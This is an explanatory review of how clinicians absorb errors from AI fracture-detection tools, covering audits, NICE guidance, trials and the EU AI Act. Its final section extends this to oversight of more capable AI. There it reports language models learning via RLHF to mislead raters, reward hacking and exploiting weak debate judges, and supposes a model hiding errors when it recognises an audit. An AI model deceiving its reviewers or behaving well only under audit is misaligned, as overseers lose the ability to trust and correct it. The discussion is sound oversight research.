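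The model's sensitivity in Taipei also fell, from 89.5% to 74.5%, which frequency doesn't explain. Huang and colleagues think their earlier result was too favourable because they had divided the X-rays by image, not by patient, so images of the same person could appear in both training and validation.

On the other hand, the radiologists' reports that served as the reference standard missed some fractures. The researchers looked at 11 patients whom the model had marked as having a fracture, whose report mentioned none, and who also had a CT scan. Seven had a fracture. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the result can't be used to correct the 24.2%, but the true figure is probably higher.

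### What clinicians can notice

False alarms are easier to check than missed fractures, so clinicians are more likely to notice when a tool starts to produce more false alarms. They may discover extra missed fractures only when patients return in pain, possibly to a different clinician or hospital.

Two models became less accurate in different ways when researchers tested them on new patients. The Adelaide hip model missed more fractures at Stanford. *SpineMAE* reports that a leading model from a 2022 competition on neck CT scans wrongly flagged more patients without fractures in an external dataset. Its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity barely changed (85% and 86%). The table applies those rates to 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom 140 have a fracture, the same share as among Adelaide's emergency patients.

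| Model and test set | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, Adelaide | 6 | 4 |
| Hip, Stanford | 35 | 0 |
| Neck, competition | 21 | 52 |
| Neck, external | 20 | 258 |

Staff using the neck model would notice the change within days and might start to ignore the model, although it still found as many fractures as before. Staff using the hip model would find that every fracture it marked was real, so it would seem more trustworthy than it had in Adelaide, even though it missed almost six times as many fractures.

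A clinician doesn't have to become more trusting for such a drop to do harm. Take 1,000 patients with a broken hip and clinicians who find 900 of the fractures alone. Suppose that they follow the software as often as the doctor in the earlier example, abandoning 20% of their right answers when it is wrong and correcting 50% of their wrong ones when it is right. If the software's misses are unrelated to the clinicians' own, the result is:

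| | Adelaide's miss rate (4.5%) | Stanford's miss rate (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fractures corrected | 48 | 38 |
| Found fractures lost | 8 | 45 |
| Net change | 40 more found | 7 fewer found |

The clinicians' habits stay the same, but they go from benefiting from the software to doing slightly worse than they would without it. To avoid this, they would have to search unmarked X-rays more carefully, but nothing on the screen would show that they need to.

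It is unknown whether clinicians would adjust. The validation studies in Adelaide, Stanford and Zurich and the neck CT validation tested the software by itself. In Taipei, the researchers hid the model's output from the staff. If clinicians had seen it, they would have faced about 15 false alarms and between one and two missed fractures a day, and they might have learned to ignore the marks.

The closest evidence is the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where the wrong suggestions began only after ten correct ones. But the published results don't show whether the radiologists grew more cautious as the errors accumulated.

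## How hospitals and regulators check the clinician and the AI together

NICE considers the clinical risk of four fracture-detection tools low because a clinician makes the decision and a specialist reads the X-ray again later, so it allows the NHS to use them. But both may see the same wrong AI result. To find out whether they still catch the AI's errors, a hospital has to re-examine X-rays on which the clinician and the AI agreed, as well as those on which they differed. SAMURAI-Fracture, a large trial in England, should show whether AI reduces unnecessary healthcare visits, but its planned outcomes can't show how many errors clinicians adopt from the AI.

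### Why NICE considers the risk low

In January 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use the four tools for two years, until January 2027, while their makers gather evidence. The makers must report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if they fall behind. NICE has since renumbered the guidance HTG739 without changing its recommendations (NICE, 2025). It does not appear to have made a later decision.

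The committee called the clinical risk low because healthcare professionals still make the treatment decisions and AI does not replace the definitive report. But it warned that staff could rely too much on the tools, lose skill at reading X-rays and look less carefully for conditions other than fractures. It suggested that clinicians read the X-ray before viewing the AI's result, though the evidence is mixed on whether this stops them from adopting the AI's errors.

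These warnings weaken the committee's argument. A clinician who accepts every AI result still formally makes the decision, but doesn't protect anyone from the software's mistakes. NICE also wants hospitals to have a protocol for disagreements between the clinician and the AI, but a clinician who has accepted the AI's mistake has no disagreement to resolve and won't use it.

The definitive report may also come too late to prevent harm. Clinical experts told the committee that after a two-week delay, new bone may have formed around a broken wrist, in which case the patient needs a different kind of surgery. NICE's economic model did not include this harm. In the model, patients with a missed fracture return after two to four weeks and suffer only pain in the meantime.

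The risk could still be low compared with ordinary care, in which clinicians also miss fractures. If AI prevents more missed fractures than it causes, patients are safer on average, even if clinicians accept some of its errors. But nobody had measured the tools' net effect in British urgent care when NICE made its decision.

### What NICE wants the makers to measure

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) proposes two studies. In the first, clinicians diagnose a set of X-rays with and without AI, using the information they would normally have about each patient. Researchers compare both readings with a reference standard, and ideally also record the AI's result without a clinician. The second study compares patients' outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the tool, and ideally also compares them with outcomes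 at a hospital without it. Researchers count recalled patients, fracture clinic referrals and injuries that happen while a patient waits for the definitive report.

In a draft of the plan, NICE treated the ordinary definitive report as the truth. In the final version, it prefers a panel of experts who don't see the AI's result, but it also accepts two weaker methods. In the first, experts review only the cases where the AI and the unaided clinician disagree, so nobody looks for errors that the AI and clinician share. In the second, researchers follow patients over time, which mainly finds fractures in people who come back.

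Recording all three readings lets researchers measure the harm from wrong results. Suppose unaided clinicians find 70% of the fractures that the software misses, and aided clinicians find 55%. Aided clinicians then miss 15 more of every 100 such fractures. This comparison works even if different clinicians do the aided and unaided readings, provided researchers assign the X-rays at random, as NICE recommends. However, the plan calls for only each method's totals and a list of disagreements, so a maker could follow it without publishing this comparison.

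### AI-alone accuracy as a warning sign

NICE describes the accuracy of the AI alone as "a useful marker as a lower bound" for detecting automation bias. Clinicians who examine the patient and reject some of the software's errors should be more accurate than the software. If they drift towards accepting every result, their accuracy will approach the software's.

The marker works only if clinicians start out more accurate than the software. In this invented example, the software finds 90 of 100 fractures:

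| | Found without AI | Found with AI, using judgement | Found when accepting every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced clinicians | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| Beginners | 75 | 84 | 90 |

A fall from 96 fractures found towards 90 is a warning sign in the experienced clinicians, but the same drift towards 90 looks like progress in the beginners, because they find six more than before. In the Danish reader study by Bachmann and colleagues, clinicians using the AI did worse on average than the AI alone, so having it did not guarantee that they would match its accuracy.

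The beginners' patients benefit at first. But nobody now catches the ten fractures that the software misses. If the software's sensitivity dropped to 75%, as the Adelaide hip model's did at Stanford, the beginners would also find only 75 of the 100 fractures.

The aided clinicians in FRACT-AI scored about the same as BoneView alone, which could mean that they copied its answers or made a similar number of different mistakes. The comparison can also mislead after a software update, which may raise the AI's accuracy and narrow the gap even though the clinicians' habits haven't changed.

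A more direct sign of over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong results that end up in the clinician's final diagnosis. If that share rises while the software version and patient mix stay the same, clinicians are probably checking the AI's results less, whatever their level of experience.

### A workable local audit

A hospital could learn most of what it needs from a few records:

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
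|---|---|
| When the AI's result arrived, and when the clinician opened it and decided | Whether the result could have influenced the decision |
| For some X-rays, the clinician's diagnosis before seeing the result | Whether an error was absorbed or shared |
| The software version and its cut-offs | Whether errors changed after an update |
| X-rays that the software failed to process | How well clinicians manage without it |
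| A specialist's review of randomly chosen agreements and disagreements | Which errors the clinician and the AI both made |
| The AI's result for every recalled patient | Whether the AI missed the fracture or the clinician didn't use its result |

The review of agreements takes the most work. Suppose that in one month, clinicians agree with 2,000 negative AI results, and 50 of those patients have a fracture. An audit of disagreements would find none of the 50. A random sample of 200 agreements would include about five, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 50. But five in 200 is consistent with anything from about 16 to 115 missed fractures among the 2,000. Combining six months of samples would narrow the range to about 34 to 71 a month.

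Patients recalled for a missed fracture are easier to trace. If the AI had marked the fracture, the clinician may have received the result late, never opened it, or rejected it. If the AI had marked nothing and the clinician saw that before deciding, the clinician may have missed the fracture because they relied on the AI. Recalls don't include patients whose fracture nobody has noticed, so they can't replace the random sample.

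NICE's *Draft Guidance themed comments*, a collection of responses to its consultation, describes a simpler audit at Kettering General Hospital. RBfracture had a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 93.4% on 319 examinations. Two reporters checked the results separately, and a third settled disagreements. The first two were scoring the software, so they presumably saw its output. The published figures also don't cover the emergency clinicians' own diagnoses. Three months into the six-month period, the hospital switched to an upgraded version because it had found gaps in accuracy, so the overall figures may not describe either version well.

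### How many fractures an audit needs

A clinician can't judge the software's accuracy from memory, because a reliable estimate takes hundreds of fractures. The number required is:

fractures needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 92% to within 3 percentage points:

1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 314

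If 30% of X-rays show a fracture, it would take about 1,050 X-rays to collect 314 fractures. A clinician who sees three fractures per shift would need 105 shifts, and would have to find out the correct diagnosis every time. The software would miss only about 25 of the 314, so one or two memorable mistakes could easily distort the clinician's impression of it. Kettering's sample contained about 102 fractures, so its sensitivity estimate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way.

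Measuring how often clinicians adopt the AI's errors requires a large audit. Estimating a rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 cases in which a clinician could adopt an error. For missed fractures, these are cases where the AI misses a fracture that the clinician would have found alone. If the AI misses 8% of fractures and clinicians would find 80% of those alone, there are 6.4 such cases per 100 fractures. The audit would therefore need about 3,800 fractures, each with a diagnosis recorded before the clinician saw the AI's result.

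An NHS trust with 800 fractures a month, the number the SAMURAI-Fracture researchers expect, would take nearly five months to collect that many. Small departments would have to pool their records with other departments using the same version of the AI.

### The definitive report as a second check

The definitive report protects patients best when its author can't be misled by the same AI result as the first-line clinician. But clinical experts told NICE that radiology staff would have access to the AI's results when writing the report, according to NICE's replies to the consultation.

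Suppose that the software misses 100 fractures, and that the first-line clinicians miss 40 of them too. The next table shows what might happen to those 40 patients if seeing the negative result makes the specialist less likely to find the fracture:

| | Specialist doesn't see the AI's result | Specialist sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 40 that the specialist misses | 10% | 25% |
| Patients recalled | 36 | 30 |
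| Fractures nobody has found | 4 | 10 |

A hospital that counted recalls would think its first-line clinicians had improved, even though more patients were going home with an undetected fracture. The percentages are invented, but in the study by Taib and colleagues, an AI's misses seem to have misled experienced breast-screening readers in the same way.

Hiding the AI's results from specialists also has a drawback, because a correct mark might show them a fracture they had overlooked. They could keep that benefit by saving their report before opening the result. An audit would only need to hide the result from the specialist for a random sample of patients.

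Fast reporting also makes the AI less useful. A consultant radiographer told NICE that one emergency department tried a fracture tool for just over a year and then decided not to install it permanently. Specialists there reported every X-ray by the next day, so the department thought the AI would add little protection.

### The SAMURAI-Fracture trial

SAMURAI-Fracture tests the AI software RBfracture in emergency departments and minor injury units run by four NHS trusts in the Thames Valley. Novak and colleagues divided the sites into three groups. Each group uses the AI in alternate months for six months and is randomly assigned to start with it on or off. This lets the researchers compare the same hospitals with and without AI. They aim to include 45,000 patients and will use the same software version throughout.

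The trial's main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary contact with the health service after a wrong diagnosis. These contacts include repeat visits and phone calls after a missed fracture, and fracture clinic appointments after a false alarm. The researchers sized the trial to detect a fall in this share from 5.5% to 4.0%. They will also count recalls for missed fractures and measure time in the department, costs and patients' quality of life.

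ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026) lists Radiobotics, the maker of RBfracture, as the funder and Oxford University Hospitals as the sponsor. The statistician who analyses the data won't know which months the AI was on. Recruitment began in January 2026. The register gives December 31, 2026 as the completion date and lists no results.

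The protocol describes SAMURAI-Fracture as the world's first randomised trial to measure the clinical and economic impact of fracture AI in emergency care. But Milvue had already told NICE about a French trial of its own software with almost the same design. That trial had finished recruiting and was due to complete its analysis in mid-2025.

The main outcome can't show whether clinicians absorbed the AI's errors, because it combines the AI's benefits and harms in one figure. Suppose that without AI, 2.5% of patients have an unnecessary contact after a missed fracture and 3.0% after a false alarm. If these became 3.0% and 1.0% with AI, the total would fall from 5.5% to 4.0% and the trial would succeed, even though the AI had led to more missed fractures. The separate count of recalls might expose this. But the specialists see the AI's result only in the months when it is on, so any fractures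 they miss because of it would lower recalls in those months and make the AI look better.

The trial could still provide good evidence on absorbed errors. After it ends, the researchers could run the same version of RBfracture on the X-rays from the months without AI. They could compare how often clinicians missed the fractures that the software missed in the months with and without AI. If clinicians missed 30% of these fractures with the AI off and 45% with it on, the AI would account for 15 percentage points. Specialists who couldn't see the AI's results would need to re-read a sample from both sets of months to find the fractures that both the clinicians and the software missed.

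### Whether clinicians lose skill

Deskilling means that clinicians become worse at reading X-rays without AI after working with it. Unlike over-reliance on a particular result, it would also affect patients whose X-rays the software never analysed. One respondent to NICE's consultation pointed out that if staff came to depend on the software, a technical failure would cause a sudden rise in errors. Such failures interrupted the 2025 Leipzig study.

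The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

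The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not be the cause. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed in the second. The patients may also have differed. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to rule out these explanations.

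Colonoscopy resembles fracture reading in that the doctor searches for something that may not be there while software marks suspicious places. But the fracture studies described so far don't compare clinicians' unaided accuracy before and after months of using AI, so it is unknown how much skill, if any, they lose. Beginners may instead fail to develop a skill that the Polish doctors already had. NICE accepts that AI could affect how radiologists and reporting radiographers develop their expertise, and recommends that they read X-rays before looking at the AI's output, partly to maintain their skills.

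SAMURAI-Fracture could supply some of the missing evidence. Clusters that start with the AI off provide a month of unaided readings before anyone has used it, and two more months of them later. If clinicians missed more fractures in each successive month without AI, that would suggest deskilling. The researchers already plan to adjust for habits that carry over from one month to the next. However, six months may be too short for much skill to fade.

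### The legal duty of human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override it.

Fracture software should fall under this rule. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an assessment by an outside body, or a safety component of one. The four tools that NICE allowed are class IIa medical devices, which need such an assessment under EU law.

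The duty does not apply to them yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

The duty may also reach medical devices in a different form. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, says that the European Commission should be able to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to another section of the Act's list of regulated products, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to products in that section. Instead,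 the laws on those products are to adopt matching requirements over time, including one on human oversight. The July 2026 amending law still treats medical devices as part of the original section.

Even when it applies, Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong AI results clinicians may accept, and it doesn't explicitly require makers to test how many they do accept. A maker might try to comply by adding a warning about automation bias to the training material. That could help a doctor who notices a fracture line and is tempted to defer to the AI's negative result, but not one who stopped searching before reaching the scaphoid. Technical standards could set a stricter test, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk AI, and it covers quality management.

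The AI Act does not bind hospitals in England, but British radiation rules require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray, so a hospital can't leave the diagnosis to the software. A clinician who glances at the image and copies the AI's answer could still appear to meet that requirement, and the hospital would need an audit to notice.

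## What the evidence implies for oversight of more capable AI

The fracture evidence gives good reason to expect that people who oversee more capable AI will also accept some errors they could have caught, but it doesn't show how many. A first-line clinician can read an X-ray without help and often learns the right diagnosis later. Someone who checks a long answer from a language model may have neither advantage. Overruling a model that is almost always right usually makes the answer worse, so the value of a human check also changes as models improve.

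### The argument from fractures to other AI

The inference from fracture reading to AI oversight in general needs four premises:

1. Clinicians sometimes follow a wrong fracture result when they would have been right alone.
2. They do so mainly because attention is limited, errors are rare, time is short and feedback is poor.
3. People who oversee more capable AI work under the same conditions.
4. Nothing about more capable AI makes its errors easier to catch.

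Good evidence supports the first premise, though the rate varies widely. When the AI was wrong, residents gave up about 1% to 3% of their right answers in Berlin and 12% to 33% in Leipzig. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), seven orthopaedic doctors in Milan looked for spinal fractures on X-rays before and after seeing an AI's output. In 50 readings the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 5 of them (10%). This figure should be treated with caution because seven doctors reading the 12 X-rays described would give 84 readings, but the published counts add up to 288.

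The second premise is weaker. People also follow wrong answers when errors are common and they have plenty of time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and could change their answer. They spent about seven minutes on each question and knew that the model was sometimes wrong. The model's own answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and in 120 of those 192 cases the participant also ended up with the wrong answer.

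Poor feedback probably does contribute. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and found that people and AI performed better together in experiments where participants learned how each case turned out and also received AI explanations. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so this is only an association.

### Rarer errors and longer answers

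The third premise mostly holds, and some of the conditions get worse as AI improves. The Leipzig software was wrong in 13% of cases, so a clinician using it would encounter an error about once in every eight cases. If a model is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer encounters about one error in every 100 answers and gets less practice at recognising them.

Each check can also take much longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. Some of the reviews criticised the papers' code. One expert thought a criticism was right but had not read all the code. Another checked a claim with Claude Code, a second AI tool.

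Software developers describe a similar burden in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which covers AI tools that comment on proposed code changes. In the study, 53% of developers reported comments that were too long or complex, and 39% reported too many comments. Because these are self-reports, they don't measure how many faults in AI-written code get past reviewers.

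### Reviewers who can't do the task alone

The fourth premise depends most on whether the reviewer could have done the task without the AI. If not, the reviewer would have made most of the accepted errors alone too, and so offers little protection against them.

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were close to this position. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Questioning the model therefore helped people reach the right answer in about a fifth of the cases where its own answer was wrong.

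An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. Many may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

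*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests another reason written answers are harder to oversee. A clinician can verify a box that the AI draws on an X-ray by looking inside it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly helped physicians, so the result may depend on the task and how physicians use the model.

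### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether wrong advice misleads physicians who have studied AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's advice on three cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group given error-free advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it gave any protection.

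A later trial tested a way to help physicians judge when to trust the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score covers cases with right and wrong advice, so the gain could come from rejecting errors, accepting good advice or both.

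A reviewer who gets the facts right may still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast-imaging cases. For each case they read a written report with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, but saw no images. When the estimate was wrong, they still chose the right BI-RADS category in 93 of 150 readings. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), however, they chose the management plan that fitted the AI's wrong estimate. For example, a resident might classify a lump as suspicious but recommend only routine screening because the AI gave it a low risk.

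Wrong estimates affected residents with less training much more. Early-stage residents chose the right plan 77.3% of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

Atman and colleagues conclude that residents defer to the AI more readily on treatment than on classification. Their totals don't support this contrast. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents chose the right plan in 101 readings, and they can have chosen the right category in at most 75 of these. So in at least 26 readings (17%) they chose the right plan after choosing the wrong category, although the paper reports 4.3%. The study also had no readings without an AI estimate, so some of the 18 mismatches might have happened without the AI.

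A hospital that audits its clinicians only by comparing their recorded findings with the AI's would overlook one who sees a fracture but sends the patient home because the AI marked nothing.

### Models that learn from their reviewers

Fracture software learns from labelled X-rays, so its training doesn't reward it for persuading the clinician. Developers often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. This training can reward errors that raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models can learn to mislead people in this way.

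This can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch even if their skill stays the same. Suppose a model makes 50 arithmetic errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and misquotes 50 sources, of which they catch 30%. They catch 60 of the 100 errors. If training then removes only errors like the 60 they caught, 5 arithmetic errors and 35 misquotations remain. At the same rates, reviewers would catch 15 of those 40, or 38%, down from 60%.

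Researchers have since looked for training methods that are harder to exploit. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task well) than standard training on feedback from another AI. But Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to debate before a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit that judge.

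A capable model might also hide errors deliberately. Fracture software gives the same result whether or not anyone will audit the case. A language model that recognised an audit could behave well only during it, and the audit would then underestimate the model's usual error rate. The fracture studies don't show how well people would oversee a system that conceals its mistakes.

### Using AI to check AI

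More capable AI can also help people find errors, which counts against the fourth premise. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant at Google DeepMind that helped people fact-check AI output. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust was more appropriate.

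In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of help, showing them the AI's answers directly, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points compared with no help when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not, but since their accuracy did not fall, they may have made many of the same errors without help.

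Debate has had some success with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether non-experts could choose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single AI that argued for one answer. The improvement with debate is encouraging, but with only about 90 judges in that group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

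*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9 points from debate and none from a single adviser. Both experiments compare debate with an adviser that may have to defend a false claim. In ordinary use, a model usually gives the answer it considers right, so it is much harder to do better than simply trusting it. When Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers, people's final accuracy was 73%, compared with 75% for the model alone. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve accuracy overall.

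AI judges did not benefit as consistently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Oversight may also get harder as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including one about hidden faults in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

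### When overriding the AI raises accuracy

Suppose every case has two possible answers and the reviewer intervenes only when they disagree with the AI. Each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's total, and each wrong override removes one, so the reviewer improves on the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. Campagner and colleagues prove a version of this rule and publish counts from seven clinical studies. In the table, an override means the clinician kept their first answer although the AI disagreed.

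| Task | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Knee MRI | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
| Bowel growths | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
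| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. For knee MRI, the problem was mostly under-reliance. The radiologists corrected only 16% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, though they also abandoned only 9% of their right answers when it was wrong. Only the studies in the last two rows used a real AI system instead of simulated output, which may partly explain their better results.

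Overrides become harder to get right as a model improves. The next table shows 1,000 hypothetical cases with a reviewer who is right in 80% of them when working alone, assuming that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Only the reviewer is right | Only the AI is right | Disagreements in which the reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
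| 90% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

With the best model, the reviewer would have to recognise the 8 disagreements out of 206 in which overriding the model is worthwhile. The reviewer's confidence may help, since people in the debate experiments were right in 75% of the 28% of judgements they felt surest about, compared with 61% overall. But 75% accuracy is still far too low to pick out those 8 cases.

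Experiments on other tasks fit this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 of them in 2024 and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that in those experiments, involving people often lowered performance when the AI was better.

That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without outlying results. People with AI did better when each handled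 different parts of a task, although the experiments were not designed to test this.

### Errors of unequal cost

The 50% rule treats all errors as equally bad. When they are not, an override is worthwhile if the reviewer's chance of being right is greater than:

cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + cost of leaving an AI error in place)

If missing a hip fracture is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a doctor should override a negative AI result whenever the chance of a fracture is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should dismiss a fracture that the AI has marked only when more than 90% sure that it isn't there.

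A reviewer who is right in only 31% of disagreements could therefore do more good than harm by overriding the AI's negative results, even though accuracy would fall. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that asks permission to delete a company's database. If a mistaken deletion would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, a person should stop the agent whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%.

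### Equal accuracy, different shared errors

Accuracy alone can't show whether a reviewer is any use as a check. Suppose that an AI and three reviewers each read the same 100 X-rays and each get 90 right:

| Reviewer | Errors shared with the AI | AI errors the reviewer could catch | Disagreements with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Reviewer A never disagrees with the AI, so A can't catch any of its errors. Reviewer C could catch all ten errors, but also disagrees in ten cases where the AI is right, so C would have to know which disagreements to pursue.

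An AI reviewer may fail on the same cases as the model it checks if the two had similar training. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. On panels that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. On panels made up of copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### A human decision on every case

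The best argument for having a human decide every case is that only a check before the AI's output takes effect can protect the person it affects. A clinician also knows things that the software doesn't, such as where the patient feels pain, and someone has to answer for the decision. Because some errors are much worse than others, the clinician can be useful without being more accurate than the AI.

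NICE takes this position for fracture tools. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe related expectations from the World Health Organization, the EU's AI Act and the US regulator, the FDA. These call for qualified professionals to be involved, for effective human oversight, or for attention to how people and AI perform together. Such expectations are less demanding than requiring a fresh human decision on every case.

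The fracture studies support this position best where the readers are skilled. The Milan doctors were right in 83% of the cases where they overrode the AI, and the Berlin residents rejected most of BoneView's false alarms. But less skilled clinicians with AI often did no better than the AI alone, and in Budapest nobody knows whether the radiologists opened the AI's results. Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee a real check, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against keeping a person in the process only as a formality. The position is also weaker when AI takes on tasks that no available reviewer could do alone.

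### Independent sampling and audit

People could instead examine a sample of cases thoroughly, without seeing the AI's answer. In ten hours, a specialist could glance at 1,200 X-rays for 30 seconds each, or spend six minutes on each of 100, reading the notes and any later scans as well. The quick review might catch more individual errors, but the thorough one gives a better estimate of how often the AI is wrong, including when the clinician makes the same error.

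Some failures are visible only across many cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone had tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time had no way to measure either rate.

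The review proposes that hospitals evaluate override rates and tests of clinicians' unaided skill as safety measures. Atman and colleagues suggest periodic checks of AI output against the truth. Both propose using these measures alongside clinicians' decisions, so neither supports completely replacing those decisions with audits.

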